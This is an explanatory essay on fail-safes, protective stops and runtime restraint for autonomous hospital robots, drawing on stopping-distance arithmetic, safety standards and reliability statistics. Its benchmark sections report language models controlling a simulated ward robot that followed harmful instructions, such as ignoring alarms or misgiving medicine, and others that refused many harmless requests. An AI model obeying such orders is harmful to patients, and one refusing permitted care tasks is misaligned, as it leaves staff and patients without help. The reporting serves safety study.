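# Fail-safes and restraint for autonomous robots in healthcare and other safety-critical settings

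## Autonomous robots in care and other dangerous work, and what restraining them means

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without a person directing each movement. Hospitals use such robots to carry specimens and medicines, factories use them to move parts, and drones and driverless cars are similar machines. Any of them can injure someone, so engineers add fail-safes, which bring a machine to a safe condition when something goes wrong. Restraint is a broader term for any mechanism outside the robot's decision-making software that can stop the robot, limit it or replace its commands. Machinery has had both for decades. The newer difficulty is that the software being restrained increasingly includes a model that learned its behaviour from data and has no written rules for an inspector to read.

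### Sensing, deciding and acting

A robot runs in a loop that repeats many times a second. Sensors such as cameras and laser scanners measure the scene, software picks an action, motors carry it out, and the sensors then measure the scene the robot has changed. In their survey of safety in such systems, *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the main practical difference between a robot and a chatbot to this loop. Because the loop runs through the physical world, momentum and contact can amplify a mistake before anything corrects it. An image classifier that does no damage on a server becomes dangerous when its output controls a robot's wheels.

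Suppose a hospital delivery robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards, using an arm to press the lift buttons. It travels at 1.0 m/s, a slow walk. When a person steps into its path, it takes 0.2 s to react, and its brakes then slow it at 1.5 m/s². It covers 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 m during the reaction time and another v²/2a = 1.0²/(2 × 1.5) = 0.33 m while braking. It therefore stops after 0.53 m, about 0.87 s after the person appeared. Better software can't shorten the braking distance at that speed and with those brakes, but poor software can easily lengthen the distance covered before braking starts. If the robot takes a full second to recognise the person, the total stopping distance grows to 1.33 m.

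How much of the loop comes from training varies widely. A welding arm that repeats a programmed path uses no training. A more capable machine may use a trained network to recognise people and doors, while hand-written code plans the route and sets the speed. In newer robots, more of the decisions come from foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Vision-language-action models go furthest, turning camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. *Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots* (Nandi, 2026) gives the example of NVIDIA's GR00T N1, which converts what a robot sees and senses directly into motor commands. A robot of this kind may produce no readable intermediate result, such as "person, two metres ahead, moving left", for another program to check.

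A robot's autonomous component is the part that chooses actions, whether learned or hand-written. Embodied AI means AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot or other machine. Feng and colleagues reserve the term for systems with learned intelligence, so the welding arm counts as a robot but not as embodied AI. They divide the whole machine into four layers. From bottom to top, these are the sensors, motors and power supply; the operating system and message-passing software; the perception and planning models, including any vision-language-action model; and the cloud services that train those models and send out updates. A restraint can sit well below the model it restrains, and Feng and colleagues call the bottom layer the last line of defence against physical harm.

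### Hazards, risks and integrity levels

Safety engineers use "harm", "hazard" and "risk" in narrow senses. Harm is injury or damage to health. A hazard is a potential source of harm. On the delivery robot, the moving base is a hazard, and so are the joints of the arm, which can trap a finger. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. If the base moves at the same speed in a locked storeroom and on a ward full of frail patients, the hazard is the same, but the risk is much greater on the ward.

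A safety function is a function whose failure would raise the risk of injury. On the delivery robot, one example is the function that cuts the drive and applies the brakes when a laser scanner detects a person too close. Playing a chime on arrival is not a safety function, so it doesn't have to meet the same engineering standard. How demanding that standard is depends on the integrity level, a grade for how rarely the safety function may fail dangerously. If the scanner loses power and the robot halts as a result, the function has failed safely. It has failed dangerously if the scanner freezes and keeps reporting an empty corridor, because the robot then keeps driving even when someone is in its way.

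Two scales are in common use. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. ISO 13849, which covers machinery, has performance levels from a to e. For a function that operates continuously or often, three of the grades compare as follows.

| Safety integrity level | Matching performance level | Dangerous failures allowed per hour | Shortest average interval allowed |
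|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | b or c | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| SIL 2 | d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours (114 years) |
| SIL 3 | e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours (1,140 years) |

These intervals look very long for one robot but shorter across a fleet. A hundred robots working 18 hours a day accumulate about 657,000 hours a year, so a protective function that only just met performance level d could fail dangerously somewhere in the fleet about once every eighteen months. Most of those failures would injure nobody, because an injury would also require a person to be in the robot's way before anyone noticed the fault.

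The grade applies to the safety function, not to the robot as a whole. The hourly rates cover only random hardware breakdowns. The standards handle design mistakes separately, through rules on how engineers specify, build and test the function. If a camera works perfectly but the trained network behind it overlooks a patient in a dark dressing gown, the rates in the table do not cover the event, because no part has broken.

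### Stopping, limiting and replacing commands

Stopping is the simplest restraint. A person triggers an emergency stop by hand, typically with a red button. The machine's own safety system triggers a protective stop, for example when the scanner detects someone too close. Either usually suits the delivery robot, which can stand still in a corridor, but may not suit a machine that is holding up a patient.

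Limiting leaves the autonomous component in control but narrows what it can do. A separate controller caps the speed of the base, the force of the arm or the area the robot may enter. If the learned planner commands 1.4 m/s and the cap is 1.0 m/s, the robot moves at 1.0 m/s. The cap doesn't reduce the planner's errors, but it cuts the energy of a collision at that speed by about half, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

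The remaining form of restraint replaces commands. A backup controller is a simpler, better-verified controller that takes over when the main one is about to break a bound. On the delivery robot, it might only steer to the wall and park. A safety filter checks each command and, if the command would lead to danger, changes it as little as possible, perhaps by sending the robot slightly wider round a wheelchair. Both belong to runtime assurance, the practice of watching a system while it runs and intervening before it leaves its safe bounds.

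Robots that take spoken instructions also use a guardrail, which checks the meaning of an instruction or plan before the robot carries it out. A guardrail can block a bad plan before anything moves, but it cannot replace the other checks. Feng and colleagues point out that an instruction with no harmful words can still produce a hazardous movement. Checking the text also does not establish whether the motion is safe in a particular corridor.

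This list deliberately excludes careful training. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts safety measures by when they act: while the system plans, while its policy (the learned rule that turns observations into actions) proposes a movement, or while the robot carries the movement out. Training a policy to propose gentler movements may well prevent injuries, but it does not count as restraint because it relies on the same component whose mistakes restraint is meant to guard against. The survey also found only limited evidence for safety measures at the policy stage. Timing matters in long tasks, according to the survey, because a robot can look competent at every step while an early error, such as a misunderstanding about which bottle the nurse meant, stays hidden until the robot hands the bottle over.

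### How autonomous the machines are in late 2026

Most surgical robots have little or no autonomy. Researchers grade surgical autonomy from level 0 (none) to level 5 (a full procedure without a surgeon), a scale described in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a 2026 review. Another 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, puts most commercial systems at level 0. Surgeons used the da Vinci system, a familiar example, in 2.68 million procedures in 2024, according to Nandi, and directed every movement. Its newest version adds force feedback and far more computing power, but a surgeon at a console still controls the camera and instruments, as Nordqvist (2026) notes in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*. Regulators expect more autonomy before long, and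 the US Food and Drug Administration scheduled a public workshop, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities*, on autonomous and remotely operated devices for 2 and 3 December 2026.

Laboratory systems have gone further. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* recounts how the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) rejoined cut bowel in four pigs and placed its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons did. The clearest example of a learned system is SRT-H, from Johns Hopkins University. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran it on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, none of which had been used in its training, and it succeeded on all eight without human intervention. It performed the clipping and cutting stages of gallbladder removal, not the whole operation, as some news coverage implies. It grasped the neck of the organ, placed three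 clips on the duct and cut it, then did the same to the artery.

SRT-H consists of two learned models. The high-level model takes in camera images and outputs the next task in plain language and, if needed, a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". It also outputs a flag indicating which of the two applies. The low-level model turns the chosen instruction into instrument movements. The team trained both models on about 18,000 demonstrations. According to the *SRT-H* project page, the operator deliberately started some of these from a botched position, such as a missed grasp, and showed how to recover.

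Recovery matters because errors compound. The clipping and cutting stages have 17 separate tasks, and if each succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed only about 84% of the time. In the team's videos, the clip applier aims at both tubes at once in one case and overshoots in another, and the high-level model corrects it each time. These recoveries are impressive, but the same learned system both makes the errors and catches them. If the high-level model missed an error, nothing outside that system would catch it.

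Eight successes out of eight are also too few to rule out a high failure rate. A system that failed on 31% of gallbladders would still succeed on eight in a row about one time in twenty. The training conditions, at least, were favourable. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which describes the training data, reports that the team dissected each organ beforehand until both tubes were clearly visible, and excluded about 10% of organs for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. In a living patient, a robot would also have to handle bleeding, moving tissue and unselected anatomy. Nandi reports that robots with substantial independent clinical roles have not yet reached routine use.

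In July 2026, a team from the University of California San Diego reported in *Nature* that humanoid robots under remote control had performed two operations on live pigs. The American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) makes clear that people steered the machines, although the headline of ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Surgie' the humanoid robot makes history with world-first live animal surgeries* (2026) could suggest that a robot surgeon worked alone. The operations are evidence of what a human-shaped body can do with surgical instruments, but not of how well a humanoid would make its own decisions.

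The robots that already move on their own among patients and visitors are delivery robots. HCA Florida JFK Hospital uses robots from Relay Robotics to carry specimens, medications and equipment, and NEURA Robotics launched a robot that moves empty beds in September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026). The nearest real counterpart to the robot with the 0.53 m stopping distance is Moxi, a wheeled robot with an arm made by Diligent Robotics. Diligent has worked in more than 25 US hospitals and began rolling out a second version of Moxi in August 2026, according to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026).

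Moxi has a long record for the field. According to The Robot Report, the company counts more than a million deliveries and gives an average task time of 20 to 26 minutes. That comes to roughly 330,000 to 430,000 hours of work, less than half of the million hours that performance level d requires, on average, between dangerous failures of a single safety function.

The second version also differs from the machine that built up much of that record. Diligent's chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, told The Robot Report that the first Moxi often had to move conservatively, and that the new one can move "with more confidence without compromising safety". The company attributes this to better sensors, perception that runs 10 to 15 times faster, and a learned model of hospital surroundings that it keeps retraining on the fleet's experience. It also says that all safety and autonomy behaviours run on the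 robot itself, so Wi-Fi dead spots do not interrupt them. These are the company's own claims. If they are right, a learned model now helps determine how cautiously the robot moves down a corridor. Because that model changes with each round of training, safe deliveries made before retraining are only partial evidence of how the robot will behave afterwards.

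## The argument for restraint, premise by premise

Moxi's retraining raises the general problem that a learned component can behave well for years without anyone being able to show how safe it is now. The argument for restraint starts from that problem and has four steps.

1. A robot can cause physical harm quickly, and some of that harm is permanent.
2. Neither training nor testing can show, on its own, that a learned component is safe enough.
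3. Engineers can show that a simpler, separate mechanism is dependable, provided that it promises only something narrow.
4. That promise should therefore rest on the separate mechanism.

For the delivery robot, the promise might be that the base stops before it touches anyone the laser scanner can detect. A promise that the robot will never harm a patient would be too broad. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that whoever makes a safety promise owes evidence for it. Without that assumption, a hospital willing to trust a robot because of its good record could accept every fact below and still reject the conclusion. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend a version of the assumption, arguing that where people set numerical limits on other risks, they should not exempt software.

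### Harm that outruns correction

Machines that act directly on the world can do harm that people may not be able to correct or oversee, as Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021) point out in *On Healthcare Robots*. One of their examples is a surgical robot that powers down mid-operation.

A person may have very little time to stop the delivery robot. Suppose a porter needs 1.5 s to notice that the robot has failed to detect a patient and to press the emergency stop. At 1.0 m/s, the robot travels 1.5 m in that time and another 0.33 m while braking, so the porter can prevent a collision only if the patient is more than 1.83 m away. An automatic stop needs only 0.53 m, so it could prevent some collisions that the porter could not, and such a collision could break a frail patient's hip.

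People have more time to intervene when a mistake takes effect slowly. If the robot brings the wrong medicine, a nurse may have several minutes to read the label before anyone swallows it. Speed is therefore a strong reason to restrain the robot's movements automatically, but a weaker reason to restrain its errands that way.

### What failure-free hours can show

If dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n per hour. To show a rate below one per million hours, the robot must run for 3 million hours (about 340 robot-years) without a dangerous failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

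| Rate to show, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One robot running non-stop | A hundred robots, 18 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 5.5 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 4.6 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 46 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 4,600 years |

Performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. Even if Moxi's whole working record had contained no dangerous failures, it would show only that the rate was below about seven to nine per million hours.

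Engineers made this point long before robots used learned models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered an aviation target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy of the system, they would expect to wait more than a million years for a single failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait was still 114 years. They concluded that testing is infeasible for verifying failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. They classed rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ as moderate reliability, and a robot held to performance level d sits at the strict end of that range. Testing such a robot to prove its reliability would be slow and expensive, but it could be done with a large enough fleet.

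The method still fails if programmers fix faults as they appear, because the frequent faults tend to appear early while the rare ones stay in the program. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time, and estimated that finding the last bug that mattered would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

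Littlewood and Strigini also argue that an observer with no prior opinion who watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it even odds of lasting another 1,000. By the same calculation, its chance of lasting another million hours is about 0.1%. Stronger confidence requires something else, such as knowledge of how the program works, which is scarce for large learned models.

These calculations assume that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, and that only a long run without failure can rule this out. Retraining a model changes far more than a typical repair does. If a company retrained its hundred robots every month and counted only the hours since the last change, it would never have more than about 55,000 hours, enough to show a rate of one failure per 18,000 hours. The earlier hours are still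 some evidence, but nobody has a good way to say how much. Moving the robots to a different hospital raises a similar doubt, because reliability depends on the surroundings as well as the software.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubts are whether the simulator is realistic enough and whether failures are identified correctly. For example, a test in a simulated corridor without glass doors cannot reveal that the robot fails to see glass. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but acknowledges that it is very hard to demonstrate the highest levels of reliability that way.

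### Seventy-two language models in a simulated ward

Hours of operation without a collision are little evidence of how a robot will respond to an instruction it should refuse. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested how 72 language models respond to such instructions. Each model planned the actions of a robot in a simulated room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor, and could choose from 11 skills, such as moving to a place or picking up an object. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, 30 in each of nine categories. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

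The mean violation rate was 54.4%, and individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. This gap is a problem for hospitals, because rules on patient data often favour models that run on local computers. Most model families did worst on instructions that resemble ordinary orders, such as ignoring an alarm or changing the settings of a life-support machine, and more often refused instructions to steal or vandalise.

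Two remedies did little to reduce violations. Extra training on medical material lowered the violation rate in only 7 of 14 comparisons between a medical model and its general-purpose counterpart. Nakao and Takemoto also added a reminder to act responsibly to the prompts of the 17 worst models, and the models' mean violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, one small medical model refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, which would make it useless as an attendant.

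The 54.4% figure needs some discounting. The study judged simulated plans and assumed that the robot would carry out each skill correctly. Extended reasoning, which might have helped models notice the harm, was off for every model except the Gemini Pro ones, where users cannot disable it. A single AI judge scored the responses, although the researchers checked 45 by hand. Newer models did markedly better, and the newest in the study date from April 2026, so the figure is probably too high for the models a hospital would choose today. The test also measured how often models obeyed harmful orders, not how often a robot would injure someone during ordinary work.

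Even so, the best model broke the principles on about 17 of the 270 instructions. By the 3/n rule, even 270 correct refusals would have shown only that the violation rate on instructions of that kind is below about 1.1%.

### What a simpler mechanism can promise

Even though a protective stop is a simple mechanism, engineers would need the same 3 million hours to test it if they ignored its inner workings and only waited for it to fail. They can test it faster because it has one function, which they can trigger as often as they like.

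Suppose a technician moves a test dummy into the scanner's field every ten seconds. After 30,000 correct stops, which take about 83 hours, the 3/n rule puts the stop's chance of failure below 1 in 10,000 each time it has to act. Suppose also that the learned planner never steers dangerously close to anyone in 3,000 hours of supervised driving, which is less than two days' work for a hundred robots. The same rule puts the rate of dangerous approaches below one per 1,000 hours. Multiplying the two figures gives less than one unstopped approach per 10 million hours. Showing that rate by driving alone would take the hundred robots 46 years. When the company retrains the planner, it has to repeat only the 3,000 hours of driving.

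This is the best reason to rely on a separate mechanism, but the multiplication holds only if the planner and the stop fail independently. If both miss a person behind a glass door, the true rate could be much higher than the product. The test stops must also resemble real ones, with blankets, wheelchairs and people lying on the floor. A fault that develops after weeks of running won't show up in 83 hours, so engineers also rely on the failure rates of the parts and on inspection of the design.

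Inspection works only if the mechanism is simple. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that mathematical verification is practical only when engineers design the system for it, with few interacting parts. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that putting a function into hardware does not help if the function itself remains complicated. They thought proofs might one day give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. In 2011 they contrasted the vast software of air traffic control with nuclear protection systems that could, in principle, consist of a few lines of code. A scanner-triggered stop is near the small end of that range, but a mechanism that has to recognise distress in a patient's face is not, so the argument gives no reason to trust it more than the planner.

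The promise has to be limited to the conditions under which the mechanism works. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) states the general rule that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a claim of dependability must be explicit. For the delivery robot, an explicit claim would state the speed, the floor surface, the heaviest load and the smallest object that the scanner must detect. For decades, engineers have paired capable controllers that they cannot verify with plainer ones that they can, and have let the plainer ones overrule them. *GURU* (2026) traces this division of labour to the Simplex architecture, described in 2001.

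### Training safety into the model

Some researchers would focus on making the model itself safer. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this view before arguing against it. Its supporters point out that training on human feedback or written principles can change a model's behaviour substantially. A well-trained model might also avoid dangers that no engineer thought to list. Nakao and Takemoto's results offer some support, since newer models violated the principles less often without any outside mechanism. One family of medical models also did consistently better than its general-purpose counterparts, so specialised training does not necessarily make a model less safe.

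Kim and colleagues reply that training alone leaves nothing to stop the robot from carrying out a bad decision. They add that real-world data contain few catastrophic failures, so a model is trained least on the cases that matter most. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) goes further, arguing that training improves average behaviour but offers no protection when conditions change or someone words a request to deceive the model. "No protection" is surely too strong, since a better-trained model will often cope better with new conditions too, but training doesn't provide a dependable limit on how often the model will fail in them.

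Training also has drawbacks. Among the Claude and Gemini models that Nakao and Takemoto tested, those with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless requests. One Claude model refused about a third of them. On a ward, a refusal may mean a patient goes without water or a nurse has to interrupt another patient's care to fetch it.

Better training and a protective stop work well together. If training cut the delivery robot's dangerous approaches from one per 1,000 hours to one per 10,000, the combined risk would fall tenfold with the same stop. The dispute is over whether a hospital could remove the stop once training had become good enough. To justify that, the hospital would need evidence that the model alone achieves the low failure rate that the model and the stop now achieve together, and that evidence does not exist for a model that keeps changing.

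### Letting a large fleet supply the evidence

The statistical premise also applies to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock estimated that developers would need hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites RAND's estimate that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, a rate no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This figure follows from the same 3/n rule, with n measured in miles instead of hours.

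Using more cars and counting more common events would shorten the testing. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor responded to an estimate that a hundred cars driving non-stop would need about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. The contributor said that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour on 250 days a year, would need 14 years. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because about a million miles would then be enough to compare the cars with human drivers.

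Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They were in about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 95% fewer than the 58 expected with human drivers. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but anyone can reproduce them from published data. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and reports 81% fewer injury crashes. IIHS recoded the crash reports to leave out incidents that a human driver would not have reported to the police. Results varied more between cities, and in Austin, where the sample was small,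 Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

The objection therefore succeeds for injuries on city streets, where a large fleet can show that a machine relying on learned software hurts fewer people than human drivers do. The evidence is thinner for rarer harms and other roads. Waymo has almost reached RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no fatal crashes, and the company says it still has too few miles to judge deaths separately. Its comparison excludes freeways and combines many software releases. The average could therefore hide a fault in the latest release, although recent miles count the most because the fleet has grown.

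The record also covers the complete service, including remote assistance from people and a safety review of each release, so it cannot show how the learned software would perform without those protections. Waymo decides beforehand whether to release new software, using a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by test evidence. It does not present the record as the basis for that decision.

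Hospital robots have much smaller operating records. At an average of 25 mph, Waymo's mileage represents nearly 11 million hours of driving, at least 25 times Moxi's total. Fleet evidence also arrives only after the public has borne the risk of producing it. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* suggested a more realistic use for this evidence, asking how much each safe mile adds to the confidence already justified by the many precautions taken before a vehicle goes on the road. For a hospital robot, a well-tested protective stop could provide much of that initial confidence.

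### When the machine is safer than the person

If a machine injures fewer people than the humans it replaces, restraints that slow it down or delay its introduction may lead to more deaths. At Waymo's reported rates, human drivers have about three more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that human surgery goes wrong quite often, so a moderately dependable surgical robot might reduce the overall risk, partly by operating where a human surgeon could not.

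This is a good argument against demanding near-perfect evidence before any deployment. Littlewood and Strigini allowed for it in their 2011 article by suggesting that society could openly accept a less stringent requirement early in a system's life. They regarded that as a political decision about acceptable risk, which nobody should disguise as a technical finding.

That argument is weaker against restraint itself. A protective stop that acts only when a collision is close interrupts ordinary use very little, and it may allow a hospital to introduce a robot sooner, without waiting for proof about the planner. A stop that acts too readily is more of a problem. If the delivery robot halts for every swinging door while carrying blood to an operating theatre, the delay could harm a patient outside the scanner's range. Designers should count those delays as part of the risk and measure false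 stops as well as missed ones.

The objection also depends on evidence that the machine is safer. Waymo has such evidence for injuries on city streets, but there is no comparable evidence for autonomous surgery. SRT-H's results on eight pig gallbladders cannot show that removing a restraint would save anyone.

### Dangers that no scanner can measure

The most damaging objection is that simple mechanisms detect only simple hazards. Kim and colleagues point out that a filter on physical movement cannot detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous. A robot could also place a soft toy on a hot stove without a collision or excessive force. One of Nakao and Takemoto's test instructions was to give patient A the medicine labelled for patient B, which a robot could do with slow, gentle movements well clear of people. Another was to ignore a sounding alarm. A protective stop would not help there,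 because the danger is in doing nothing.

Harmless instructions can also cause trouble. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that is told to go to a pallet while its map is out of date. A check on the wording passes the order, and a motion controller that relies on the same map passes the movement. Although Or heads a company in this field, the example is sound regardless, and it shows that even a simple mechanism needs accurate measurements to work.

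This objection has no full answer, because the argument for restraint covers only dangers that engineers can express as a measurable quantity, such as distance, speed or force. Kim and colleagues would add guardrails on the robot's plans. But many guardrails use language models themselves, with the same weaknesses in unfamiliar conditions, so they can reduce risk but can't support the kind of guarantee that a protective stop can.

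Engineers can sometimes turn a question of meaning into a simple measurement. The delivery robot could keep each medicine in a locked drawer that opens only when the code on the package matches the code on the patient's wristband. Matching the codes requires no medical knowledge, and a technician could test the lock thousands of times in a day. But someone has to foresee each danger before engineers can build a check for it, and this lock would still release a correctly labelled drug to a patient with an unrecorded allergy.

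## Safe states, and when stopping does harm

A protective stop helps only if people are safer once the machine has stopped. They usually are when a delivery robot halts in a corridor, but not when a ventilator stops pumping air into someone who cannot breathe without it. Before engineers design a stop, they have to decide what condition the machine should end up in and what must keep working until it gets there.

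### What makes a state safe

A safe state is a condition that the machine can enter and hold, and in which the risk of harm is acceptably low. The risk need not be zero, since someone can trip over a parked robot. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, express the "can enter" part as a probability. For a robot in state x when the stop begins, they define

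V(x) = Pr(the robot reaches its final posture within a time limit, with no failure on the way).

Failures include falls, collisions and joints that exceed their limits. The robot counts as stoppable in state x if V(x) is at or above a threshold the engineers choose. The same test works for a wheeled robot. Standing still is a safe state for the delivery robot, but at 1.0 m/s it needs 0.53 m to stop, so it cannot stop in time if a person steps out 0.4 m ahead.

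A fail-safe design brings the machine to a safe state when a fault occurs. A fail-operational design keeps an essential function going after a fault, because stopping would be dangerous. This requires spare equipment, such as a second battery or motor, and only delays the need for a safe state. Once a ventilator is running on its last battery, one more fault would end ventilation, so staff need a way to bring about a safe state before then.

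In degraded operation, the machine carries on but does less. Suppose the delivery robot has a front and a rear scanner, and the rear one fails while the robot is in a lift doorway. Stopping there would jam the lift, so the robot could creep forwards at 0.3 m/s to the nearest alcove, with reversing disabled. At that speed it needs only 0.09 m to stop.

### Stop categories and power-off brakes

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for robot arms. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. In a category 1 stop, the machine brakes under control and cuts the power once it has stopped. In a category 2 stop, it also brakes under control but keeps the power on.

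The stop categories are not numbered in order of safety. Category 0 relies on the fewest working parts, but the machine loses control of its motion. Category 1 needs the motors and their controller to work a little longer. Category 2 needs them to work for as long as the stop lasts, but keeping them powered helps when a machine has to hold a load or resume quickly.

Cutting the power does not necessarily stop a machine, because wheels can coast and an arm can drop under its own weight. Many electric robots therefore have power-off brakes. Typically, an electromagnet holds the brake open against a spring while current flows, and the spring closes the brake when the power is cut. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, says in its technical manual that electric robots stop faster and more safely than hydraulic or pneumatic ones, and warns that a leaking hydraulic line can let an arm fall on a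 worker.

The delivery robot's stopping distance of 0.53 m assumes a level floor. On the way down a 1-in-12 ramp, gravity cancels about 0.8 m/s² of the 1.5 m/s² of braking, so the robot needs about 0.93 m to stop. A scanner field set for level corridors would be too short there.

A person triggers an emergency stop and the machine triggers a protective stop, but both can slow the machine in the same way. On the factory robots in ABB's *Robot stopping functions*, either can be category 0 or category 1. According to Kollmorgen's *stop and emergency stop function*, an emergency stop must be available at all times, but ABB warns that it is no substitute for safeguarding.

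### From a factory arm to an exoskeleton

The right stop depends on what the machine is holding up, holding on to or keeping alive.

| Machine | Safe state | What must keep working, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Still, with brakes closed and power off | The motors, for about a second |
| Surgical instrument holding tissue | Still, with its grip unchanged, until the surgeon can free the tissue | The grip, often for minutes |
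| Ventilator | The patient breathing by other means | The air supply, until staff take over |
| Powered exoskeleton | The wearer seated, or standing with support | The leg joints, for several seconds or more |
| Two-legged robot | Standing in balance, or resting on a support with power off | Balance control, for as long as it stands |

The factory arm is the easy case. In a category 1 stop, the ABB arm in *Protective stop and emergency stop* uses its motors to brake for about a second and then cuts the power. Engineers can also calculate how reliable the power cut is. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens emergency-stop circuit that ends in two contactors, heavy-duty switches that disconnect the motors. The circuit's calculated rate of dangerous failures is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one per 136 million hours,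 and the contactors contribute a fifth of that.

Even for a factory arm, cutting the power may not be enough to make it safe. If the gripper needs power to stay closed, it drops its load. If the arm has pinned someone against a fixture, the brakes that close when the power is cut hold the person there, so rescuers need a way to release the brakes and push the arm back.

A ventilator has no safe stopped state for a patient who cannot breathe unaided. If it stops pumping, the patient needs air from another source, such as a bag that a nurse squeezes by hand. Suppose the alarm brings a nurse within 60 s and connecting the bag takes another 30 s. The ventilator must then supply air for at least 90 s after the fault, and a sensible designer would allow far longer in case the nurse is busy with someone else. A valve that opens to room air when the machine fails is a good fail-safe only for patients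 who can breathe on their own.

A powered exoskeleton straps to a person's legs and moves the joints. If it goes limp in mid-step, a wearer with paralysed legs falls, and if it locks, the wearer may topple with one foot in the air. After a fault, it has to finish the step and then lower the wearer into a chair. If the step takes 1.5 s and sitting down takes 5 s, the joints must keep working for at least 6.5 s. If no chair is within reach, the exoskeleton must hold the wearer upright until someone brings one. Joints that resist movement even without power would at least slow a collapse.

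### Operations that stop partway

A surgical robot that detects a serious fault usually has to stop with its instruments inside the patient. Opening an instrument's jaws could release a clamped artery, while keeping them shut could tear tissue if anyone moved the arm. Holding still with the grip unchanged is usually the least bad choice, but it leaves the patient under anaesthetic while the team decides what to do next.

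*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) provides the largest historical record of how often problems interrupted robotic operations. It covers 10,624 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2000 to 2013, when US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures. In 1,104 reports (10.4%), the problem interrupted the operation. Teams restarted the system in 3.1% of all reports, converted to another surgical technique in 7.3% and rescheduled the operation in 2.5%. These figures add up to more than 10.4% because some teams took more than one of these steps, such as restarting the robot and then converting.

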